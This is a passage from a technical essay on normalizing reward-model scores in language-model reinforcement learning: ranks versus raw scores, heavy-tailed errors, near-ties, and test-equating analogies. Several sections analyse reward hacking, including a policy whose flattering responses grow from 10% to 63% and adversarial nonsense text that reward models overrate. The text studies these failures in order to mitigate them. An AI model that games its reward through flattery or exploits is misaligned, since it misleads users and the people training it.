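$$g(q)=\frac{e^{q/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}=\frac{e^{q/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, training on ranks makes the top-ranked response about 10 times as likely, and no response gains more than that, however high its score. If the policy trains on raw scores with the same $\beta$, a score 5 points too high multiplies the response's odds relative to any other response by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

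That comparison favors ranks, because the same $\beta$ is a much weaker penalty when scores vary by several points than when ranks vary between 0 and 1. A fairer comparison lets both policies drift equally far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The rank-trained policy drifts by 1.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) at $\beta=0.1$, and a score-trained policy drifts equally far at $\beta=0.62$. If a rare response should have had an average score but was scored 5 points too high, training on scores makes it about 870 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with 10 times for training on ranks.

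Group ranks give weaker protection, because the competition improves along with the policy. Let $F(q)$ be the share of the policy's responses with reference rank at most $q$. At the equilibrium of the penalized contest described earlier, $F'(q)$ is proportional to $e^{F(q)/\beta}$, which gives

$$F(q)=-\beta\ln\!\big(1-(1-e^{-1/\beta})\,q\big)$$

The top response is then $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ times as likely as under the reference model, or about 2,200 times at $\beta=0.1$. The policy also drifts further, by 2.7 nats. GOPO uses group ranks, so the tenfold limit doesn't apply to it.

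### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, but are no more useful than it.

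For example, suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. One response in a billion scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produced responses scoring above a million once in every 100,000, the average would rise by the same 15, but the divergence would be 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy gets a large reward without improving its ordinary responses.

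Reference ranks prevent this failure. They lie between 0 and 1, so moving 1% of responses to the top raises the average rank by only 0.005. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward also prevents it.

But they also prove a result about selection that applies to ranks too. Suppose we keep only the responses whose score exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to what it was before selection. Ranking preserves the order of the scores, so selecting the top responses by rank keeps the same responses and has the same effect.

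Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model wrongly adds 100 to the scores of a random 1% of responses. The top 10% by rank then have an average quality of 1.62, close to the 1.75 they would have without errors. The top 1% are all wrongly scored responses, and their average quality is 0. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained on reference ranks draws 9.5% of its responses from that top 1%, so most of its responses are still good. At $\beta=0.001$, one of the settings in Matrenok and colleagues' programming runs, almost all of its responses would come from that top 1%.

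It is unclear how often reward models have errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that score highly on one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above ordinary responses, and the reference model was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a later attack, TOMPA, which searches for token sequences directly and finds meaningless text that reward models rate abnormally highly. Rank normalization would remove the margin by which such text outscores other responses, but would still rank it first.

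Another remedy is to keep the scores and change the penalty. The KL divergence averages over everything the policy writes, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare response can add little to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases more heavily. In their runs with distorted scores, the stronger reward model's ratings rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. This remedy preserves real large differences in score, which matters for tasks such as stock trading, where Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would give an agent no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

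### Exploits that are already common

The tenfold limit offers little protection against an exploit that the reference model already uses often. Suppose that a tenth of its responses flatter the user, and that the reward model ranks all of these above everything else. Their reference ranks run from 0.9 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$, their share of the trained policy's responses is

$$\frac{\int_{0.9}^{1}e^{10q}\,dq}{\int_0^1 e^{10q}\,dq}=\frac{e^{10}-e^{9}}{e^{10}-1}\approx 1-e^{-1}=0.63$$

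Training therefore raises the share of flattering responses from 10% to 63%. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of reference responses takes the top ranks, it grows to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}}{1-e^{-1/\beta}}$$

An exploit that starts at 1% reaches 9.5%, and one that starts at 30% reaches 95%. At the group-rank equilibrium with the same $\beta$, an exploit that starts at 1% reaches 54%, and one that starts at 10% reaches 77%.

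How much the reward model overrates flattery matters when training on scores but not when training on ranks. If the other responses all score nearly alike, training on scores at the same $\beta$ would raise flattery's share from 10% to only 10.9% when flattery adds 0.01 to the score, but to almost 100% when it adds 5. The two methods give the same result when flattery adds 0.27. Ranks increase flattery less than scores do when it adds more than that, and more when it adds less.

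### Near-ties

Ranks do the most harm when responses are close in quality. Let the reward be $r=f+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is true quality with standard deviation $s$ and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. If both are normal, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

and the correlation between their ranks, in a large group, is

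$$\rho_{\text{rank}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The table compares two prompts with the same noise, $\tau=1$.

| | True quality varies by 0.2 | True quality varies by 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation between observed and true ranks | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Pairs of responses in the right order | 56% | 85% |
| Wrong sign after mean-centring, for a response one standard deviation above average | 42% | 2% |
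| Mean square of GOPO's advantages | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The third row is for a group of eight and uses a calculation from *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026). The paper notes that most responses lie closer to the average than in this case, so they get the wrong sign more often.

GOPO and z-scoring both give the two prompts updates of the same size, even though the first prompt's ranking is mostly noise. Mean-centring doesn't remove the noise, but it makes the first prompt's advantages only 46% as large as the second's. GOPO's updates are also noisier overall. Choi and colleagues show that the noise in an update is proportional to the mean square of the advantages, which makes the variance of GOPO's updates 1.71 times that of z-scoring's in a group of eight. They expect ranks to be more robust than z-scores when groups are large.

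Bias does more lasting damage than noise because it pushes in the same direction on every prompt. Suppose a reward model's only error is that it favours length, and differences in length move its scores by 0.5 on the same two prompts. The combined push towards length is 0.45 times as strong as the push towards quality under mean-centring, and 0.87 times as strong under z-scoring or ranks. The ratio almost doubles because length largely decides the order on the prompt where quality hardly varies.

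Most of the evidence on near-ties comes from z-scoring. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses the same model of quality plus noise to argue that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and the score on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division had little effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of a prompt's z-scored update is at least proportional to the noise variance divided by the total reward variance.

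*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It trains language models to recommend items and tests using the share of respondents who named the recommended item as the reward. The results are part of why it settles on a right-or-wrong reward instead. If only one of the eight lists in a group scores above zero, z-scoring gives it the same advantage whether 1 or all 40 respondents named its item. One run diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 nats. Another model trained well with the same rewards and an added length control, so the paper regards the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. Ranks have the same problem in this case, because the list comes first however many respondents named its item.

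*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes near-ties as a cause of reward hacking in image generation. The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO magnified the gaps. Training with one reward model made the images oversaturated, and training with another made them unnaturally dark. Having a separate model compare images in pairs, and rewarding each image by its win rate, substantially reduced the reward hacking. But win rates still spread from 0 to 1 when the images are nearly equal, so near-ties can still produce large updates. Any improvement on those groups has to come from the judge ordering similar images more accurately.

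Ordering errors are also most common among near-ties. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained models on comparisons simulated from true scores, which were either left unchanged or replaced by evenly spaced ranks. Even spacing widens the smallest gaps. With little data, the models trained on the ranked version put substantially more pairs in the right order, and the advantage shrank as data increased. This experiment replaced the scores before the comparisons were made, whereas ranking a finished reward model's scores widens the gaps only after the model has made its ordering errors.

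### Keeping near-ties small

One remedy is to treat small gaps as ties. The trainer picks a tolerance $\delta$ and computes

$$u_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}w(r_i-r_j)$$

where $w$ is 1 if the gap exceeds $\delta$, 0 if it is below $-\delta$, and one half in between. A smoother version uses the preference probability that the reward model predicts, $w(d)=\sigma(d)$. In the earlier comparison of two groups of eight, scores spanned 0.01 on one prompt and 3 on the other, and GOPO gave the best response +2 on both. With predicted probabilities on the same scale, the best responses get +0.006 and +1.27. The trainer must not divide by the standard deviation afterwards, since that would undo the change.

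Both versions bring back some dependence on the reward model's scale. If all of a reward model's scores double, fewer gaps fall within the tolerance. Noise can also hide a near-tie by spreading the scores apart. In the two-prompt example, noise alone gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of 1.41. A tolerance of that size would tie 67% of the pairs on the prompt where quality hardly varies, but also 35% of the pairs on the other prompt.

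Averaging scores reduces the noise itself. Averaging four scores with independent errors raises the rank correlation on the near-tied prompt from 0.19 to 0.36. But reward models trained on similar data may share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) averages across responses instead, pulling together the scores of those that the reward model represents similarly in its last layer. This gained up to 8.27 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 over ordinary GRPO. Randomly reassigning the representations made results worse than GRPO, which suggests that the similarities carried useful information. Shrinking all scores towards the group's mean had little effect, as one would expect, because it changes neither the z-scores nor the order. Smoothing across similar responses can change the order, so a trainer could apply it before ranking.

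Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* did in some runs. This controls the overall step size and leaves near-tied prompts with small updates.

### Flattening gains above a good response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a transformation that keeps the size of score differences but flattens them at the top:

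$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a good enough response to the prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, $u$ is the log-probability that an annotator would prefer $y$ to that response. An extra point of reward adds almost a full point to $u$ when $y$ scores far below the reference, but almost nothing when it scores far above.

Suppose two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty strength of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10. The transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01, which seems more sensible because a reward model can hardly tell such responses apart.

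The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $\sigma(-t)$, which is always below 1, so unlike ranks, the transformation never widens a gap between rewards. It only partly protects against overrated responses. At a penalty strength of 0.1, overrating a response that belongs at the reference score can multiply its odds by at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But if a response belongs 5 points below the reference and the reward model places it at the reference, its odds are multiplied by $e^{43}$.

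Their 2024 experiments used a small PaLM 2 model as the policy, reward models with 220 million parameters, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of the untrained policy's responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference responses. Policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates than policies trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to both a prompted PaLM 2 judge and a larger reward model. These policies also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

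Centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than raw scores. The log-sigmoid did worse because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. The curve flattens at a particular score, so the constant affects how it transforms the scores. Ranks are unaffected because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their order.

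The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, but adding the transformed rewards favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at a penalty strength of 1. In the paper's experiments, policies trained this way were more balanced between the two goals.

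### How an error's effect depends on the policy

Counting ordering errors isn't enough to predict how well a reward model will train a policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the same error can slow learning, have no effect or speed it up, depending on which responses the policy already produces. In their simplest model, each response has its own parameter $\ell(y)$, which raises its probability and changes during training at the rate

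$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is tiny. Errors among responses that score below average are also mostly harmless, since training makes all of them less likely anyway.

The helpful errors are those that score mediocre responses too low. Suppose the best response deserves 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more common than the best one, its parameter grows faster, and the policy concentrates on it. Learning then almost stops, because most sampled responses earn about the average reward. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy concentrates on the best one without this delay.

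Ranks shorten the delay but don't prevent it, because the best response starts out rare and the policy still moves to the mediocre one first. Once only those two responses remain, with the best at probability $p$, the difference between their parameters grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. $\Delta$ is 0.2 for the scores and 0.5 for group ranks, so the policy escapes the mediocre response 2.5 times as fast with ranks. If the mediocre response scored 0.99, it would escape 50 times as fast. Ranks magnify small differences in score, which turns noise into large updates but helps here because the order is right.

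Shang and colleagues used these results to try to improve on ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. Ranking accuracy is the share of test comparisons where the preferred response scores highest. Their variant doesn't count a mistake if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and correlated each measure with the resulting gains, as judged by a separate reward model. Their variant usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative.

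These policies learned from scores, so the weak correlations don't show how well accuracy would predict the results of rank-based training. A policy can learn slowly from scores when the reward model orders responses correctly but gives them only slightly different scores, and ranks would remove that obstacle. Accuracy would still have to be measured on the responses that the policy writes. In the same experiments, accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts.

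The same reasoning applies to hand-designed rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. Ranks would preserve the partial credit, because an answer that meets one constraint still outranks an answer that meets neither. To withhold partial credit, a developer has to give both kinds of answer the same score before ranking, so that they tie.

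## What test equating says about comparing scores across prompts

Rank normalization treats second place out of eight the same way on every prompt, whether the eight responses are superb or terrible. Testing bodies have faced a similar problem since the 1920s. An exam that runs several times a year needs new questions each time, or candidates could learn the answers in advance. Testers call each set of questions a *form*, and some forms are harder than others despite the writers' efforts. *Equating* adjusts scores statistically so that they mean the same thing on different forms. In *Equating Test Scores (Without IRT)*, Livingston (2004) describes a real test where a reported score of 187 required 107 marks on the hardest of three forms and 114 on the easiest. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) points out that an error in the conversion can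 affect every candidate's score.

### Three ways to match two forms

Livingston defines two scores as equivalent if they represent the same relative position in a group of test-takers. Equating methods differ in how they measure that position. *Mean equating* uses points above or below the group's average, and *linear equating* uses standard deviations above or below it. *Equipercentile equating* uses the percentile rank, which is the percentage of test-takers with lower scores plus half the percentage with exactly that score. The three methods correspond to mean-centring, z-scoring and rank normalization, and the percentile rank treats ties the same way the group rank does.

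Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formulas for converting a score $x$ on form $X$ to the scale of form $Y$:

$$l(x)=\mu_Y+\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X),\qquad e(x)=G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

The linear conversion $l$ uses the group's means and standard deviations on the two forms. The equipercentile conversion $e$ maps a score $x$ on form $X$, with percentile rank $F(x)$, to the score on form $Y$ that has the same percentile rank.

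Suppose five candidates take both a hard and an easy form of a 100-mark exam:

| Percentile rank | Score on the hard form | Equipercentile conversion to the easy form | Linear conversion to the easy form |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 74 | 94 | 105.3 |
| 70 | 52 | 90 | 83.2 |
| 50 | 40 | 82 | 71.2 |
| 30 | 34 | 70 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 61.2 |

The equipercentile column is the list of scores the candidates got on the easy form. The linear method gives the best candidate an impossible 105.3 because the two score distributions have different shapes, and a linear conversion can't turn one into the other. The hard form spreads out the strong candidates and bunches the weak ones, while the easy form does the opposite. The methods agree when the distributions have the same shape.

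A percentile rank on one form rarely has an exact match on the other, so testers interpolate. In one of Livingston's examples, a score of 45 on one form has a percentile rank of 53.41. On the other form, 48 has a rank of 52.99 and 49 a rank of 57.07, so the 45 converts to 48.10.

### Prompts as test forms

The testing literature is about exams, so applying it to language models is an analogy. A prompt corresponds to a test form, the responses that the policy samples correspond to the test-takers, and a reward corresponds to a test score. Equating should remove the effect of the form's difficulty, which corresponds to the reward model's constant and unit on each prompt, while preserving differences in the test-takers' ability, which corresponds to the true quality of the responses.

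*An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) includes an exercise that shows when equating matters. If a scholarship goes to the top 1% of candidates on each test date, equating the forms can't change who wins, because everyone on a given date took the same form. If it goes to the top 1% over the whole year, equating can change the winners. Likewise, a trainer needs a common scale to pool responses from many prompts and keep the best tenth, but not to pick the best response to each prompt.

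Each update to the shared parameters also implicitly compares rewards across prompts, because prompts with larger advantages have more influence on the update. Mean-centring already removes any constant offset between prompts, so only the unit of reward matters here. Z-scoring and ranking both set that unit as if responses to every prompt varied equally in quality.

### The conditions for equating

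Percentiles can be matched between any two tests, even a spelling test and a driving test. The matching counts as equating only under strict conditions, including five that Dorans and Holland (2000) discussed in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. Moses calls the conditions aspirational, since real exams never meet them perfectly, but pairs of prompts usually fall much further short.

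Equating requires that two test forms measure the same thing. Two arithmetic problems built from one template might meet this requirement, but a proof and a letter of condolence call for different skills, even if one reward model scores both. For tests of different skills, Moses describes a weaker goal called comparability, in which the match between scores holds only for the group of test takers whose scores were used to make it.

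Both forms must also be equally reliable, and preferably highly so. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers instead of noise. In the earlier pair of prompts with the same noise, true quality had a standard deviation of 0.2 on one and 2 on the other. Their reliabilities are

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+1}\approx0.04\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2^2}{2^2+1}=0.8$$

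Moses notes that aligning two sets of independent random numbers would have no predictive value, and ranking the first prompt's responses comes close to that. He also reports an argument by Dorans that testers should match the distributions of two different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or higher, where knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Below that threshold, the advice is to predict one score from the other instead. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.8 could not correlate above 0.18.

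Prediction would weight prompts very differently from ranking. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the best estimate of how far a response's quality is above average is how far its score is above average, multiplied by the reliability. For a response scoring one standard deviation above average, that estimate is 0.04 on the first prompt and 1.79 on the second, a ratio of 1 to 46. Mean-centring weights the same two responses 1 to 2.2, and ranking weights them equally. Even mean-centring therefore gives the near-tied prompt too much influence by this standard. However, prediction requires an estimate of the noise and a unit of quality that means the same on both prompts.

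*Symmetry* requires the conversion to work in both directions, so that if 40 converts to 82, then 82 converts back to 40. Percentile matching meets this requirement, but prediction doesn't, because a predicted score always lies closer to the average than the score it came from. Prediction is therefore unsuitable for equating exams, but a trainer who wants the best estimate of quality doesn't need symmetry.

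*Equity* means that it shouldn't matter to test-takers which form they get. Frederic Lord proved in 1980 that this can't hold exactly for imperfect tests unless the forms are parallel, in which case, as Livingston quotes him, "there is no need for any equating at all". On the same two prompts, a response whose true quality is one point above its prompt's average can expect a rank of 0.76 where quality hardly varies and 0.66 where it varies widely, because more of the responses it competes with there are better than it.

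The last condition, *population invariance*, is that the conversion should not depend on which group of test-takers is used to compute it. If the policy's median reward is 2 on one prompt and 5 on another, percentile matching treats those two scores as equal. If training then raises the first median to 4 and leaves the second at 5, a 4 on the first prompt now matches a 5 on the second, although the reward model hasn't changed. Reference ranks avoid this shift by keeping the comparison group fixed, but a different reference model could still produce a different match.

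Dorans and Holland introduced two measures of how far a conversion departs from invariance. Moses gives the version for a single score as

$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma_Y}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\big(e_g(x)-e(x)\big)^2}$$

where $e_g$ is the conversion based on subgroup $g$, $w_g$ is that subgroup's share of the test-takers, and $e$ is the conversion based on everyone. A trainer could run the same check by treating responses from several different models as the subgroups. A large value would mean that the match between two prompts says more about the models than about the prompts.

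### When a model is better at one prompt than another

The most serious problem is that percentile matching requires the groups taking the two test forms to be equally able. Exam boards can arrange this by handing out the forms alternately. With enough candidates, the two groups are then almost equal in ability.

Sampling all the responses from one policy doesn't have the same effect. Each response is written for a particular prompt, unlike a candidate, who exists before receiving a booklet. The same policy may write excellent summaries and poor proofs, and the sampling doesn't remove this difference.

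Kolen describes what happens when a testing programme ignores such differences. Suppose it tests in February and August, and rescales scores so that each group averages 50. If the August candidates are stronger, a candidate who knows this would do better to take the test in February. The programme also can't tell whether candidates are improving over the years, because the average is always 50. Group ranks have the same limitation, since their average is always one half.

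The loss is easiest to see with right-or-wrong rewards, where a score of 1 already means the same thing on every prompt. Suppose the policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With ties counted as one half, the ranks in a large group are

| | Solved 90% of the time | Solved 10% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.45 |

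A wrong answer to the hard problem ranks almost as high as a right answer to the easy one. This doesn't harm the update, because right and wrong answers differ in rank by one half on both problems. It would be harmful if the trainer used the ranks to pick the best responses from a pooled dataset, to find the prompts the policy needs to practice more, or to measure progress.

Differences in spread affect the update, since ranking and z-scoring both magnify the differences on a prompt whose responses get nearly equal scores. Magnifying them would be right if the reward model had merely spaced its scores more closely on that prompt for the same differences in quality, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it has.

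### Anchor items and anchor responses

Exam boards often can't give two forms of a test to equally able groups, because each test date has its own form and its own candidates. They usually deal with this by including some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both forms. If one group does better on these questions, it is probably more able.

In Kolen's example, Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and Group B averages 77 on Form 2. Each form has 100 questions, 20 of which appear in both. Group A gets 65% of the shared questions right and Group B gets 75%. How hard Form 2 is then depends on how much more able Group B is:

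| Group B's assumed lead in ability | Implied difficulty of Form 2 compared with Form 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 points easier |
| 4 points | 1 point easier |
| 10 points, as on the shared questions | 5 points harder |

Assuming the groups are equal in ability, as ranking does, leads to the opposite conclusion from taking the shared questions at face value. The 4-point lead, Kolen's illustration of what a formal method might estimate, reverses the conclusion again. The shared questions provide evidence about ability, but using that evidence to adjust scores still requires assumptions.

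The anchor also has to represent the whole test. Kolen imagines two groups that both average 75% on a test split equally between two kinds of question, each group being better at a different kind. If three quarters of the anchor items are of one kind, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on the anchor, and the second group wrongly appears stronger. Moses gives a long-standing rule of at least 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test. Livingston adds that the anchor items should cover the full range of difficulty, or the equating will be inaccurate for the strongest and weakest candidates.

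Prompts can't share anchors so directly. A sonnet is not an answer to a question about tax law, so scoring it on both prompts would reveal nothing about their scales. The nearest counterpart is a set of *anchor responses* for each prompt, whose quality people have graded by a standard that applies to all prompts. For example, graders might choose one adequate and one excellent response to each. If the reward model gives these the scores $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$, the trainer can convert any other score to

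$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-r_0(x)}{r_1(x)-r_0(x)}$$

An adequate response then scores 0 and an excellent one scores 1 on every prompt. The table below applies this scale to three responses on each of two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 |
| Score of the adequate anchor | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Score of the excellent anchor | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Group ranks | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
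| Anchored scores | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 |

The raw rewards are higher on prompt B, but its responses are all worse than adequate. Their quality also varies less, by 0.2 compared with 0.5 on prompt A, so mean-centring the anchored scores gives prompt A 2.5 times as much influence. Ranks, z-scores and mean-centred raw rewards all treat the two prompts identically. One anchor per prompt would reveal the difference in level but not in unit. The log-sigmoid transformation described earlier has this limitation because it uses one reference score per prompt.

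Anchored scores also have weaknesses. If the reward model gives the two anchors nearly equal scores, the denominator is close to zero and the converted scores become very large. If it overrates one anchor, every conversion on that prompt is wrong. Using several anchors at each level would reduce both risks, for the same reason that exams use at least 20 anchor items.

The reward model must also score anchors by the same standard as the policy's own responses. It might not if people wrote the anchors and the policy's style is very different. Exam boards have a similar problem because a shared question can become easier between test dates. Livingston cites questions about the geography of Iraq, which would have been easier in 2003 than in earlier years. He suggests plotting how often each group answered each shared question correctly and dropping any question far from the general pattern. A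 trainer could likewise drop anchors whose scores don't fit their human grades.

Grading takes the most work. Ordinary preference data can't supply the grades, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. People would have to judge directly whether an adequate summary is as good as an adequate proof, and for some pairs of prompts they might not agree on what "as good as" means.

### Few test-takers

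Equipercentile equating needs large samples because it estimates a whole distribution, not just its mean and standard deviation. Kolen's illustration with two forms of the ACT mathematics test uses over 3,000 candidates. In per-prompt rank normalization with groups of eight, each response is compared with only seven others, so the rank of a truly average response, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard error of 0.19.

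Score conversion is less accurate at the extremes, where scores are sparse. If scores are normally distributed, estimates from 30 responses have a standard error of about 0.23 standard deviations at the median and 0.39 at the 95th percentile. Livingston also points out that percentile matching is undefined above the highest score in the sample, so reference ranks can't distinguish between responses that score higher than every sampled reference response.

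Testers reduce these errors by *smoothing*, which replaces a sample's jagged distribution with a smooth curve of the same general shape. In a study with samples of 25 to 200 test-takers, Livingston found that smoothing improved accuracy about as much as doubling the sample size. The method he describes keeps a chosen number of the sample's features, such as its mean, standard deviation and skewness.

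Keeping only the mean and standard deviation gives a roughly normal curve, so a trainer could smooth a group's ranks by reading each z-score off the normal distribution. For the earlier group of five, this gives:

| Reward | Group rank | Smoothed rank |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The three middle responses now have almost equal ranks, as they should if their scores are accurate. But the second-best response has dropped below one half, just as its z-score was below zero. Smoothing makes the ranks depend on the sizes of the rewards again, which restores the sensitivity to an inflated score that ranks were meant to remove. Moses warns that every smoothing method adds some bias while reducing random error.

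Another option is to borrow information from other forms. According to NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list of research summaries, Kim, Livingston and Lewis tried this in 2011 on two new forms. The method improved accuracy with samples of 50 or fewer for the form that was about as hard as its reference form, which was also the case in the equatings they borrowed from. It made the equating less accurate for the other form, which was much harder than its reference form. A trainer could similarly move each prompt's standard deviation towards the batch average. This should help on typical prompts and do harm on unusual ones, such as a prompt where the responses really are all alike.

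### A long chain of comparisons

An exam board usually equates each new test form to a recent one, which it had equated to an earlier one, and so on back to the first. Small errors can add up along this chain until scores from years far apart no longer mean the same thing, which testers call *scale drift*. Moses, citing the textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (Kolen and Brennan, 2014), notes that random errors alone will cause scale drift as the number of equatings grows.

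Training on group ranks builds an even longer chain, because each step compares responses only with others from the latest policy. Livingston checks for drift by equating a recent form directly to one from several steps back. The same check in training would compare the current policy with much earlier checkpoints. In the cycle of approaches X, Y and Z, every new policy beats the one before it, so only comparisons with older checkpoints would reveal the cycle. One old checkpoint might not be enough, since the policy will sometimes beat it and sometimes lose to it as the cycle repeats. Several could be used, as on the SAT, which linked each new form to four old ones from 1994 to 2016.

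## Relative standing against an absolute standard

The education researcher James Popham gives the example of a pupil whose test shows that they can spell 90% of the 250 difficult words taught in a year (*Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, ASCD, 2014). The school could report the 90%, or it could report that the pupil did better than 78% of the class. The first report is *criterion-referenced*, because it compares the score with a defined body of knowledge. The second is *norm-referenced*, because it compares the score with other people's. Per-prompt rank normalization gives a policy only norm-referenced feedback, because it scores each response by its rank among the responses to the same prompt.

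### Glaser's distinction

The psychologist Robert Glaser set out the distinction between relative and absolute standards in 1963. During the Second World War he had tested trainee bomber crews by ranking them against earlier trainees, which worked well for filling a limited number of places. He later promoted programmed instruction, whose developers revised their materials until nearly every student learned the subject. Scores then bunched near the top, so ranking them meant little. Glaser proposed placing each student on a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, regardless of how others did.

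In 1969, Popham and Husek defined a criterion-referenced measure as one that shows a person's status on "some criterion, i.e., performance standard". Many readers took this to mean a pass mark. Glass argues in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) that this reading corrupted Glaser's idea, which was mainly about describing what a student can do. Livingston's *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (1980) also separates two ideas in Glaser's article, absolute standards and test content specified as behaviour. Both ideas apply to a policy that writes programs. Unit tests describe what a program does, and requiring it to pass them all sets a standard.

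Popham stresses that the same test can support both kinds of report. A reward can too, but only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt. A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a threshold of zero could accept poor responses on one prompt and reject good ones on another. An absolute standard has to come from another source, such as unit tests, a proof checker or graded anchor responses.

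### Objections to grading by rank

A rank doesn't show what a student has mastered, since a student who knows 90% of the words could rank near the top of one class and near the bottom of another. But *Some Limitations of Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1970) argues that norm-referenced measures seldom lack this information entirely, and that people can extract it. A teacher can do so by looking at the answers again, but a policy can't, because its update uses only the advantages.

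Ranking also puts someone last, even in a class where everyone did well. The usual defense of ranking is that selectors with limited places need to order the candidates. This applies to a policy in a sense, because its probabilities add up to one, so making an excellent response more likely must make others less likely, including some that are merely good.

Ranks also hide general progress. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) propose paying teachers by their students' ranks. They accept this limitation and suggest tracking progress with a separate test that doesn't affect pay. A trainer can do the same by measuring the pass rate on a fixed set of prompts.

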